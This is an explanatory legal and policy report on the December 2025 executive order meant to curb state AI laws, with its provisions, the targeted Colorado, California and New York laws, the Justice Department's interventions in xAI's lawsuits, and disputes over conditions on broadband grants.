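# Trump's December 2025 executive order on state AI laws

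## What does the order say, and which state laws was it aimed at?

US President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", on December 11, 2025 to curb state laws on artificial intelligence (AI). He instructed the Justice Department to sue states over such laws, told other federal agencies to use grant money and regulatory powers against them, and called for a federal statute that would override them. Congress had passed no general law on AI, so states were passing their own. Legislators in all 50 states introduced AI bills in 2025, and 38 states adopted some, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray.

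### What an executive order can do

An executive order is an instruction from the president to executive branch officials. It binds them, within the law, but not states or companies. To displace a state law, the federal government needs preemption, which follows from the Constitution's Supremacy Clause. Under that clause, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. Congress can state in a statute that it supersedes state rules (express preemption). Courts can also infer preemption from a statute's structure and purpose, for instance when a state law obstructs what Congress set out to achieve (implied preemption). A federal agency can preempt state law by regulation, but only if Congress has given it the power to do so.

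A president's statement of policy is neither a statute nor a regulation that can preempt state law. Charlie Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, a commentary for the research institute LawAI, concludes that the order does not and could not preempt any state AI law. Even a sound preemption claim has no effect until a judge accepts it, and Ropes & Gray advises companies that they must keep complying with a state law until a court strikes it down. Courts can also review the order itself, as Rik Sehgal (2026) told a Vermont House committee in *AI Executive Order Presentation*.

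The order can still affect states without a ruling, because a state that fears a lawsuit or the loss of a federal grant may drop a bill or leave a law unenforced. Bullock thinks the funding provisions have the most potential to change what states do, mainly in conservative states with small budgets and large rural populations.

### From the moratorium to the order

Trump signed the order after Congress had twice declined to limit state AI laws by statute. On May 22, 2025, the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 to pass a budget bill with a moratorium that would have barred states for ten years from enacting or enforcing rules on AI systems in interstate commerce. The moratorium exempted state laws that impose criminal penalties, according to the IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*.

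The Senate turned the moratorium into a condition on funding from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD), a $42.45 billion fund that Congress created in 2021 to extend fast internet access. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, said the bill held $42 billion hostage, but Bullock reads the final drafts as applying only to states that chose to take a share of $500 million in new BEAD money.

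Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general opposed the provision, as did the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a release celebrating Cantwell's role. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, worried about the provision's effect on state child safety and privacy laws. She agreed with Senator Ted Cruz on a five-year version with exemptions, but the deal fell apart during the voting, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now*. Blackburn then joined Cantwell in an amendment to strike the whole provision, which the Senate adopted 99–1.

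The next attempt came in the autumn, with the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. In November Trump used social media to call for a federal AI standard in that bill or another one, FedScoop reported. David Sacks, the White House's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, led a late push to add preemption language, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Again Drops Bid to Block State AI Laws*. On December 2 the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, told reporters that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for it, as Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) reports.

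By then a draft of the order was already public. Transformer's *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI* included the full text, dated November 19 and more bluntly titled "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy". It noted that one of the draft's legal theories closely resembled an argument the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published in September. That argument rests on the dormant commerce clause, the doctrine that the Constitution limits how states may affect interstate commerce even where Congress has not acted. Axios' *White House floats executive order to rein in state AI laws* (2025) said the approach would have "far less teeth than legislation".

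The signed order has almost the same mechanisms as the draft. The main change is in which state laws the White House criticized. In the draft, which a reader of the forum LessWrong transcribed in *Rumored Trump EO*, the White House attacked a California law as "premised on the purely speculative suspicion" that AI might pose catastrophic risk. It blamed such laws on people pursuing "a fear-based regulatory capture strategy", that is, stoking alarm to obtain rules that suit themselves. The White House removed both passages from the final text and criticized only a Colorado law there. Bullock saw the deletion as a small win for people worried about severe AI risks, and lowered the odds that the administration would target California's law from "virtually certain" to "merely probable".

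The signed order mentions child safety, which the draft did not. It says a national framework should protect children, prevent censorship, respect copyright and safeguard communities, and it lists exemptions, which are discussed below. Bullock had found the omission from the draft surprising, since Republican preemption proposals usually make some concession to child safety campaigners.

Some smaller edits narrowed the order's reach, at least on paper. The draft would have directed government lawyers to challenge all "State AI laws", while the final version covers only those inconsistent with the order's stated policy, a "minimally burdensome national policy framework". The draft applied the broadband penalty to any state whose laws the Commerce Department identified, while the final version applies it to states with "onerous" laws.

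### The order's instructions

Sections 3 to 8 contain the order's operative provisions. The table follows the official text, the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), with day counts converted into dates.

| Section | Who must act | Task | Deadline | State laws concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Attorney General | Set up an AI Litigation Task Force (the Task Force) whose sole job is to challenge state AI laws | January 10, 2026 | Laws inconsistent with the order's policy, on commerce clause, preemption or other legal grounds |
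| 4 | Secretary of Commerce | Publish an evaluation naming "onerous" laws (the Commerce list) and laws to refer to the Task Force | March 11, 2026 | At a minimum, laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs" or that may compel unconstitutional disclosures |
| 5(a) | Secretary of Commerce | Issue a notice making states ineligible for non-deployment BEAD funds, as far as federal law allows | March 11, 2026 | Onerous laws on the Commerce list |
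| 5(b) | All agencies | Decide whether to make discretionary grants conditional on states not enacting, or agreeing not to enforce, such laws | None | Laws that conflict with the order's policy, including those on the Commerce list or under challenge by the Task Force |
| 6 | Chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models | 90 days after the Commerce list appears | State laws that conflict with such a standard |
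| 7 | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Issue a policy statement on how the federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices applies to AI models | March 11, 2026 | Laws that require alterations to truthful outputs |
| 8 | Special Advisor for AI and Crypto; Assistant to the President for Science and Technology | Draft a legislative recommendation for a uniform federal framework that preempts state laws | None | Laws that conflict with the order's policy, minus the exemptions |

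"Non-deployment funds" are the BEAD money left over once states' plans for building networks are paid for. Bullock puts the sum at more than $21 billion, freed up when the administration restructured the programme in June 2025. "Truthful outputs" refers to AI answers that, in the administration's view, some state laws force developers to falsify. The order does not define "truthful outputs", "onerous" or "State AI law", so much depends on how officials interpret them.

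A delay in publishing the Commerce Department's list would also delay two other parts of the order. A state loses broadband money under section 5(a) only if one of its laws is on the list, and the FCC's 90 days do not begin until the department publishes it. The Task Force depends less on the list because it may take up laws from it "if appropriate" but can sue over others too.

The order exempts some state laws, but only from its legislative recommendation to Congress. Section 8(b) bars Trump's advisers from proposing to preempt otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, computing and data centre infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), a state government's own purchase and use of AI, and "other topics as shall be determined". The order doesn't place similar limits on the Task Force under section 3 or on agencies reviewing grants under section 5. As the text stands, the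 Justice Department could sue over a state's chatbot law for minors, and an agency could try to withhold a grant because of it.

Bullock reports that some commentators on the right think it unrealistic that officials would do so, because they expect agencies to avoid child safety laws voluntarily. He responds that the category has no clear boundaries, so states could recast many of the laws that the White House most dislikes as child safety measures. A blanket policy of leaving such laws alone might then require the administration to give up more than it wanted. The legislative proposal has no legal effect unless Congress enacts it, but Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that by March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to preempt state AI laws.

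### The laws in the order's path

The order describes only one state law, Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024. It is the leading example of algorithmic discrimination laws, which require developers or users of AI to guard against unlawful bias in decisions about people. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covers "consequential decisions", defined as those with a material effect on access to, or the terms of, education, jobs, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services.

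Companies that develop or deploy "high-risk" systems for such decisions must use reasonable care to protect consumers from foreseeable discrimination, and the law gives both groups a way to show that they have. According to the legislature's summary, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a developer is presumed to have used reasonable care if it gives its customers the documentation they need to assess the system, publishes a statement on how it manages the risks, and reports known risks to the state attorney general. A deployer must run a risk management programme, complete an impact assessment and review each system every year. It must also tell consumers when a system plays a substantial part in a decision about them, let them correct wrong data, and offer an appeal against an unfavourable decision, with human review where feasible. Only the attorney general can enforce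 the law.

In the order, Trump asserts that this law could make developers build models that give false answers, so that no protected group experiences "differential treatment or impact". The statute, as Bullock quotes it, defines algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact". Trump's quotation omits "unlawful", which limits the definition to treatment that breaches existing law. None of the duties in the legislature's summary requires changing a true answer into a false one. Bullock thinks the administration's legal theory is weak but also calls the statute "pretty bad" and its paperwork headache-inducing. Polis supported broad federal preemption to get rid of the law. None of its duties had taken effect when Trump signed the order. In 2026 the law became the subject of a lawsuit, and Colorado replaced it.

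California's Senate Bill 53, the law dropped from the draft, addresses a different danger. This frontier transparency law requires developers of the most capable models to publish safety plans and report incidents. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, three weeks after the order. The text, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models: large developers)* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply to developers of these models whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

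These large developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how they test for catastrophic risk, decide whether to release a model, secure it against theft and respond to incidents. "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if lives are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who report safety concerns and caps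 penalties at $1 million per violation.

SB 53 does not bar developers from releasing dangerous models. Bullock calls the law light-touch, arguing that every frontier developer already writes and publishes such protocols. The law also lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting standard in place of the state's own.

New York's version was stricter at first. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reported that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) on December 19, 2025, eight days after Trump signed the order. The text she signed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), required developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models to publish a safety protocol and report incidents within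 72 hours. It also barred them from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with critical harm defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Fines ran up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

In her signing memorandum, Hochul criticised that text for imposing "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" and announced an agreement with legislators to amend it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed on March 27, 2026, replaced the original article with one modelled on SB 53 but kept the 72-hour deadline. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* lists the main changes: a $500 million revenue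 threshold in place of the spending test, fines of $1 million and then $3 million, and a January 2027 start date.

The order's wording covers much more than these three. On the day of the signing, The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) identified other California laws that federal agencies might challenge. They include a requirement that AI makers disclose details of their training data, a requirement that they supply tools for detecting AI-generated images, video and audio, and a ban on defendants blaming the technology itself for harm. The potential targets are not all in Democratic states. Texas, Montana, Utah and Arkansas had the most AI bills signed in 2025 after California.

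### The administration's reasons

In the order, Trump first argues that state-by-state regulation creates "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes", which makes compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups". The administration adds in a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that state legislatures have introduced more than 1,000 AI bills. That figure counts proposals, most of which never become law. The Markup cites a Transparency Coalition count of just over 70 AI laws passed in 27 states in 2025, a narrower tally than Ropes & Gray's.

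Few start-ups would meet the thresholds in the California and New York laws. A small company that trained a frontier model would still need to provide a basic transparency report and notice of incidents under California's law, but not the full framework. The complaint is stronger against Colorado's law, whose duties do not depend on revenue or computing power and apply to ordinary businesses that use AI to hire or lend. Neither the order nor the fact sheet includes an estimate of what complying with any of these laws would cost.

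The administration's second complaint is that states require companies to "embed ideological bias within models". The fact sheet names California and Colorado, accusing them of considering rules that would make companies censor outputs and insert "left-wing ideology". This complaint is about algorithmic discrimination laws and has no obvious bearing on SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which regulate what developers disclose about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

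Competition with foreign rivals underlies both complaints. The order says the United States is in "a race with adversaries for supremacy" in AI, and that its companies can win only if they are free of cumbersome regulation. In a statement reproduced in the fact sheet, Trump said that without a single federal standard, "China will easily catch us in the AI race". The White House also argues that American companies should not face restrictions that their foreign competitors do not.

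The order's remaining complaint, which is closer to a legal claim, is that some state laws "impermissibly regulate beyond State borders". The fact sheet similarly objects to the most restrictive states dictating policy for the whole country. This description is partly accurate. When a developer publishes a safety framework to satisfy California, people in every state can read it, and Morrison Foerster points out that SB 53, unlike the RAISE Act, has no express limit to models developed or used in the state. Courts would have to decide whether such effects make a state law unconstitutional.

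## Can the Justice Department defeat state AI laws in court?

In the order's first year, the Justice Department went to court over state AI laws at least twice, in Colorado and Minnesota, both times in lawsuits that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had already brought. Colorado replaced its law before the court ruled on it, and an appeals court has put Minnesota's on hold without giving reasons.

### The Task Force

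The Attorney General created the AI Litigation Task Force on January 9, 2026, a day before the order's deadline. The founding memo, the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), mostly repeats the order's wording. The Attorney General or a designee chairs the group, and the Associate Attorney General is vice chair. Other members come from the Civil Division and the offices of the Deputy Attorney General, Associate Attorney General and Solicitor General, and the Attorney General may add more.

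The memo's only test for choosing cases is whether a state law is inconsistent with the order's policy. It requires the Task Force to consult four White House officials about which laws warrant a challenge: the White House counsel and the advisers on AI and cryptocurrency, science and technology, and economic policy.

In November 2026 the department announced another AI task force, which focuses on the misuse of AI rather than on state legislation. It coordinates criminal and civil enforcement involving AI and is the department's main link to the White House's Super Intelligence Force, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026).

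### The commerce clause argument

In the order, Trump named two grounds for suing over state AI laws: that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, and that existing federal regulations preempt them. The first relies on the dormant commerce clause, a limit on state laws that courts infer from Congress's power over interstate commerce. Courts applying it are mainly concerned with protectionism, in which a state burdens outside competitors to help its own businesses.

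A state law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike can still cost out-of-state businesses money. The Supreme Court addressed such laws in *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), when it struck down an Arizona rule that required growers to pack their Arizona cantaloupes inside the state. Under the Court's test, a law with only incidental effects on interstate commerce stands unless the burden is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits".

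*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) made such challenges harder to win. California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of tightly confined sows, and most of the pork Californians eat comes from other states. The producers argued that California was in effect regulating farms across the country, but they lost. According to Bullock, the main point of Justice Neil Gorsuch's majority opinion is that state laws generally survive unless they purposefully discriminate against out-of-state economic interests. But the Court did not abolish the *Pike* test, so a challenger can still argue that a neutral law burdens interstate commerce far more than it benefits the state.

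Andreessen Horowitz claims, according to Bullock, that proposals such as New York's RAISE Act "purport to have significant safety benefits" for residents but are unlikely to provide them. The argument against a state law is strongest where the law affects how companies build their models. A developer trains a model once, at great expense, and sells it everywhere, so a state rule that changes the training changes the product for the whole country, including people who have no vote in that state. Making a separate version for each state could be prohibitively expensive. If the safety benefit is also speculative, a judge has little to weigh against the burden on the whole country.

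xAI made a similar case against Colorado. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) summarises the company's complaint: the law applied to any system that affected even one Colorado resident, wherever the developer built it, and could force developers to retrain models nationwide for speculative local benefits.

Bullock considers the theory "legally dubious" when applied to the laws its supporters most often cite. He writes that those supporters usually concede that the laws do not discriminate against other states, and that they often ignore *Ross* or cite only its dissents. Even *Pike* offers them limited help. Arizona's only interest in that case was protecting and promoting its melon growers, and the Court noted that the case did not involve safety legislation, where it had long accepted local regulation. Whether the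 RAISE Act would make New Yorkers safer is a policy judgment, which the state's legislature made by an overwhelming majority. Gorsuch wrote in *Ross* that "policy choices like these usually belong to the people and their elected representatives".

Under the two cases, a judge reviewing a law like California's SB 53, which makes frontier developers publish safety plans, would first ask whether it favours local companies. SB 53 does not, because its thresholds depend on computing power and revenue, and several of the largest developers have their headquarters in California. The law also affects what companies do elsewhere, but so did the pork rule, which survived its court challenge.

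The judge would then weigh the law's burden against its benefit under *Pike*. The added burden is small if developers already publish such plans, as Bullock says, and the law does not tell them how to train a model. The benefit is some protection against rare but very large disasters. Its size is uncertain, but a challenger seems unlikely to show that the burden is clearly excessive by comparison, as *Pike* requires. Differences between states add little to the burden. A developer can satisfy both California's and New York's deadlines for reporting incidents by meeting the shorter one.

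The argument is stronger against a law that restricts the product itself. New York's RAISE Act originally banned deploying dangerous models, a provision the state has since replaced. Under that ban, a company might have had to change a model for all its customers or keep it out of the state. Bullock also accepts that some state laws could fail, such as one that burdened out-of-state developers while exempting local ones.

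### Preemption by existing regulations

To win on the order's other ground, the government must identify a federal regulation that displaces the state law. An agency must have already adopted that regulation, because a planned standard cannot preempt state law. Few such regulations exist for most of the laws at issue. Without a general AI statute, agencies have had no general mandate to write rules on how developers should test their models, disclose risks or prevent bias.

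Bullock doubts that many of the targeted laws are vulnerable without significant new federal regulation. A business facing heavy costs from a state law that federal rules plausibly preempted could sue without waiting for the Justice Department, but in December 2025 he knew of no such suit against the most notable state AI laws. Partly for this reason, he expected "slim pickings" for the Task Force.

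The lawsuits that followed have fit his prediction so far. None of xAI's four claims against Colorado was based on preemption. The case tracker AI Challenge Watch lists only free speech theories for the company's Minnesota suit, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

### The Colorado case

xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, on April 9, 2026. It asked a federal court to block the state's algorithmic discrimination law, SB 24-205, before the law took effect on June 30. The company had already sued California in December over a law requiring disclosures about training data. The trial court there refused a preliminary injunction, an order that blocks enforcement while a case proceeds, and xAI appealed, according to Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

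In Colorado, xAI added three claims to its commerce clause argument. It said the law violated the First Amendment by making xAI alter its chatbot Grok's answers to suit the state's views on fairness. It called terms such as "reasonable care" too vague to give developers fair notice of their duties. It also argued that the law violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection.

On April 24 the Justice Department asked to intervene in xAI's challenge to Colorado's AI law, which would make it a party with its own complaint, and the court agreed. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that David Sacks defended the move in the executive order's terms, saying that AI models should not have to alter "truthful output" for the sake of diversity policies.

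The department's complaint, however, relied only on equal protection, which is not one of the two grounds Trump named, although he also authorised challenges to laws that are "otherwise unlawful". This may be because the department entered the case under a provision of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that lets it join equal protection suits of "general public importance".

The Task Force's role in the intervention is unclear. Cooper and colleagues note that the department's press release does not mention the Task Force and that the complaint does not discuss effects on other states. But LexBlog says the department acted through the Task Force, and Barnes & Thornburg says the complaint does cite the order's policy.

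Enforcement stopped within days by agreement. xAI, the Justice Department and Weiser jointly asked the court to suspend the deadlines and cancel a hearing because legislators might rewrite the law. On April 27, Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung issued an order protecting companies from investigation and penalties for alleged violations up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. He gave xAI 28 days to file a new motion or an amended complaint once Weiser issued final regulations or legislators replaced the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). He did not decide whether the law was constitutional.

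Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14. It drops the old framework for "high-risk" systems and regulates automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) explains. Companies must meet transparency and documentation requirements and respect certain consumer rights. For the first three years, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix an alleged violation before taking enforcement action, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*. The law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

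The administration got much of what it wanted in Colorado, but its lawsuit was at most one cause. Polis had invited revisions when he signed the original law in 2024, and legislators postponed it in August 2025, before Trump issued the order. Objections from technology companies and investors led Polis to form a task force to redo the law, according to Axios' *Colorado lawmakers send new AI bill to the governor* (2026). He published a proposal in March, weeks before xAI sued. When Chung issued his order, the legislative session had two weeks left and nobody had formally introduced a bill, so the litigation may still have added pressure.

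The case was still open in mid-2026, after Colorado had replaced the law. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by EPIC, a privacy group that supports state regulation, says the new law removes many of the disputed provisions and may make some or all of the claims moot. McDermott expected xAI and the Justice Department to challenge the new law too. LawFuel reported that the pause also covered the new law. xAI's next motion would be due 28 days after the state finished its regulations, so the timing depended largely on Weiser.

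### Does preventing bias require discrimination?

The government's equal protection argument is about disparate impact, which occurs when a practice that is neutral on its face has worse results for one group than for another. According to Barnes & Thornburg's description of the complaint, Colorado made companies liable for such gaps on the basis of "statistics alone". To avoid liability, developers would adjust their models until the groups' results were equal. In hiring or university admissions, where places are limited, helping one group this way hurts another, so the state would be forcing companies to discriminate intentionally.

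Suppose a hiring tool recommends 40 of every 100 men who apply but only 25 of every 100 women, and the number of interviews is fixed. If the developer lowers the threshold for women until the rates match, some men lose interviews because of their sex.

But a developer can narrow a gap without considering anyone's sex. If the tool marks applicants down for career breaks, and such breaks do not predict performance, removing that factor would help both women and men who had taken time off. Colorado's law required reasonable care against *unlawful* treatment or impact, not equal numbers, and companies could show that care through documentation and reviews. Lowering the standard for one sex could itself have been unlawful treatment.

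The government's theory would threaten federal employment law as well as AI laws. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), federal law has restricted employment practices that have a disparate impact unless the job requires them. If liability for disparate impact always compels unconstitutional discrimination, that rule is in doubt too. The Court has not decided whether such rules are compatible with equal protection, though Justice Antonin Scalia warned in 2009 that it would eventually have to.

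Colorado had a harder case on the complaint's other count, which concerned an exemption in its law. The law did not treat a company's use of AI as algorithmic discrimination if the sole purpose was to expand a pool of applicants or customers "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". The government said this authorised intentional discrimination without the justification the Constitution demands. The Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-conscious university admissions makes diversity hard to defend as a justification. Colorado could have replied that widening a pool of applicants differs from choosing among them, and that the exemption did not excuse anyone from federal discrimination law. Even if a court had rejected those replies, it might have struck out only the exemption.

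The argument is of little use against frontier transparency laws because they do not deal with discrimination. The Justice Department would need another theory to challenge them.

### Minnesota's "nudification" ban

The department's next known filing concerned a very different law, Minnesota's House File 1606. It bars anyone who controls a website, app or other software from letting users "nudify" images of identifiable people by generating realistic intimate body parts that the original did not show. Companies face penalties of up to $500,000. Legislators passed the law by 197 votes to 1, according to *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026).

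xAI sued on July 27, 2026, five days before the law took effect. It argued that the ban restricts too much lawful speech because it has no exceptions for consent, art or parody. It also objected that a company can be liable without knowing what a user has made. xAI says its own rules already forbid nude images of real people without their consent. The state's lawyer replied that such rules work only after the fact, once somebody has seen an image and reported it.

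On August 18 the Justice Department filed a statement of interest, which lets the government comment on a case without becoming a party. Stanley Woodward signed it as Associate Attorney General, a post whose holder is also vice chair of the Task Force. The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban* reports that the filing took no position on whether the court should grant an injunction. The filing compared the ban with federal laws on the same harms, including the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which gives platforms 48 hours to remove flagged images.

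The department argued that federal law covers only knowing conduct and exempts matters of public concern and images of consenting adults. Minnesota's ban has none of these limits. According to the filing, the ban defines an intimate part so broadly that it could cover an AI-generated image of a shirtless man in a swimming pool. The department also cited the December order and warned states against "excessive measures that hinder American national and economic security", as Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports.

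The comparison supports xAI's claim that the ban covers harmless images. But states may generally regulate more strictly than Congress unless Congress has barred them from doing so or the state and federal rules conflict, so the comparison alone does not establish preemption.

The filing is also relevant to whether the administration will leave child safety laws alone, as some commentators on the right expected when Trump signed the order. Minnesota says it adopted the ban partly to combat child sexual abuse material made with tools like Grok's. The department criticised the law, though it said it shared the aim of fighting sexual abuse imagery.

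xAI lost at first. Judge Donovan Frank refused a temporary restraining order on July 31 and a preliminary injunction on September 4. He reasoned that a company facing irreparable harm would not have waited almost three months after the law's passage to sue, and he found that the public interest favoured the state. He did not reach the First Amendment question. On September 9 he also declined to block the law during xAI's appeal, as Miller (2026), in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal*, reports.

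The Eighth Circuit Court of Appeals then put the law on hold on October 2, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Its one-sentence order gave no reasons, as Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) notes, so there is no way to tell whether the Justice Department's filing influenced the judges. The injunction lasts during xAI's appeal and does not settle whether the ban is constitutional.

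## Can federal agencies penalise or override state AI laws?

Federal agencies can act against a state AI law without first winning a lawsuit, though a state may sue them afterwards. The order gives them four ways to do so: the Commerce list of "onerous" laws, conditions on federal grants, a policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and a disclosure standard from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Almost a year after Trump signed the order, only the FTC appears to have published anything addressing state AI laws, and its statement is still a proposal.

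### The missing Commerce list

The Commerce list would not invalidate any law. It matters because the bar on broadband funding and the FCC's deadline both depend on it.

The Commerce Department missed the March 11 deadline. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* reported more than a month later that the list, the notice on broadband funding and the FTC's statement were all outstanding. A White House official promised more progress in the following weeks and months, and the department did not respond to questions. It does not appear to have published the list by early December 2026.

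Axios said it is hard to quickly write novel policies that would stand up in court. A published list of onerous state laws would give states something specific to contest and commit the administration to a view on laws that the order does not name. If officials listed California's SB 53, they would have to explain why it is onerous for developers to publish safety plans they already write. If they left it off, California could cite the omission in a later lawsuit.

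### How $21 billion was left over

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, runs the BEAD broadband programme. Congress set each state's share of the money by a formula based on how many of its homes and businesses lack adequate broadband. A state needs NTIA to approve its spending plans before it can draw on its share.

The statute, as published on govinfo, allows states to spend the money on building networks, mapping, internet connections in apartment buildings, and programmes that help people get online, including with affordable devices. It also allows "any use determined necessary" by NTIA's head to further the programme's goals.

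Under President Joe Biden, states set aside large sums for such non-deployment uses. In June 2025, the Trump administration used NTIA's *BEAD Restructuring Policy Notice* (2025) to drop the programme's preference for fibre-optic cable, open the bidding to satellite and fixed wireless providers, and make states run a new round that favoured the cheapest bids. It also withdrew approval for non-deployment spending. Construction plans became much cheaper, and about half of the $42.45 billion was left over.

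NTIA's administrator, Arielle Roth, describes the remaining BEAD funds as savings. But under the 2021 law, states would receive their full allocations regardless of changes to the programme, according to StateScoop's *NTIA delays releasing guidance on how states can use 'nondeployment' BEAD funds*.

### Can NTIA withhold the money over AI laws?

The order relies on NTIA's power to approve spending plans. Under the statute, the agency must decide whether "the use of funds proposed" fits the permitted categories, is in the public interest and advances the purposes of the Act. The administration argues that AI applications need fast networks, so state laws that hold back AI make those networks less valuable. Bullock finds this hard to take seriously because a transparency rule for AI developers seems unlikely to stop anyone from laying cable.

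McGrail (2026), in *The AI Preemption Executive Order’s BEAD Strategy Faces Steep Legal Hurdles*, argues that states have the better reading of the statute, under which NTIA may judge only the spending itself. If a state asks for money to lend laptops to poor households, the merits of that plan do not depend on whether the state also regulates chatbots. McGrail, a former Commerce Department adviser, now works for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group.

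The rest of the statute supports this reading. When a state fails to use its allocation, NTIA must redistribute the money to other states under the original formula. If NTIA could deny a state its share for unrelated reasons, it could undo the distribution Congress chose. The statute also lists grounds for taking money back, such as poor performance, waste and fraud. State policy on AI is not among them, but the list is not exclusive, because it adds to whatever "other authority" the agency has under applicable law.

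McGrail also objects that the administration's theory has no obvious limit. Cryptocurrency applications use fast networks too, so the same theory would let NTIA withhold broadband money from states that regulate cryptocurrency strictly.

Even if a judge found the statute ambiguous, two principles of interpretation would favour the states. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide matters of "vast economic and political significance". Courts have mostly applied it to regulations rather than grants, but McGrail thinks $21 billion and national AI policy should qualify. The Supreme Court also requires Congress to state the conditions on federal grants unambiguously, so that states know what they are accepting, and the BEAD statute never mentions AI.

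States could also invoke the Spending Clause, the source of Congress's power to attach conditions to federal money. Under *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), conditions must be clear, relate to the federal interest in the programme, and stop short of compulsion. Bullock considers it at least plausible that the order's condition is too coercive. McGrail's figures are evidence against this, because the most exposed states would lose 2% to 3% of a year's spending, whereas the threat the Supreme Court rejected in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012) was to more than 10% of a state's budget. West Virginia's leftover money is roughly $570 million, about 2.8% of its $20.4 billion budget, and the state would lose it only once.

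The argument that Congress did not make the conditions clear is more promising for states, but it largely overlaps with the dispute over the statute. If Congress did not authorise NTIA to consider AI policy, it also did not warn states that NTIA might do so.

A recent immigration case shows how such a challenge could succeed. In 2025 the Transportation Department required states that received its grants to help enforce federal immigration law. It was responding to an executive order against "sanctuary" jurisdictions, which limit their cooperation with immigration authorities. States sued, and in November 2025 a federal district court in Rhode Island ruled the conditions unlawful. According to Bullock, the court found that the department had exceeded its powers under the grant statutes, violated the Spending Clause, and acted arbitrarily in breach of the Administrative Procedure Act, which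 governs how agencies make decisions. In December he cautioned that higher courts might not uphold the ruling.

States would find it harder to challenge an AI condition on BEAD money, even if their arguments about NTIA's authority were just as good. Congress exempted NTIA's BEAD decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, so states probably could not challenge the condition as arbitrary. Congress also sent all challenges to decisions under the BEAD statute to the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which must uphold a decision unless it resulted from corruption, fraud or comparable misconduct. Read literally, this rule would protect a decision based on an honest legal mistake.

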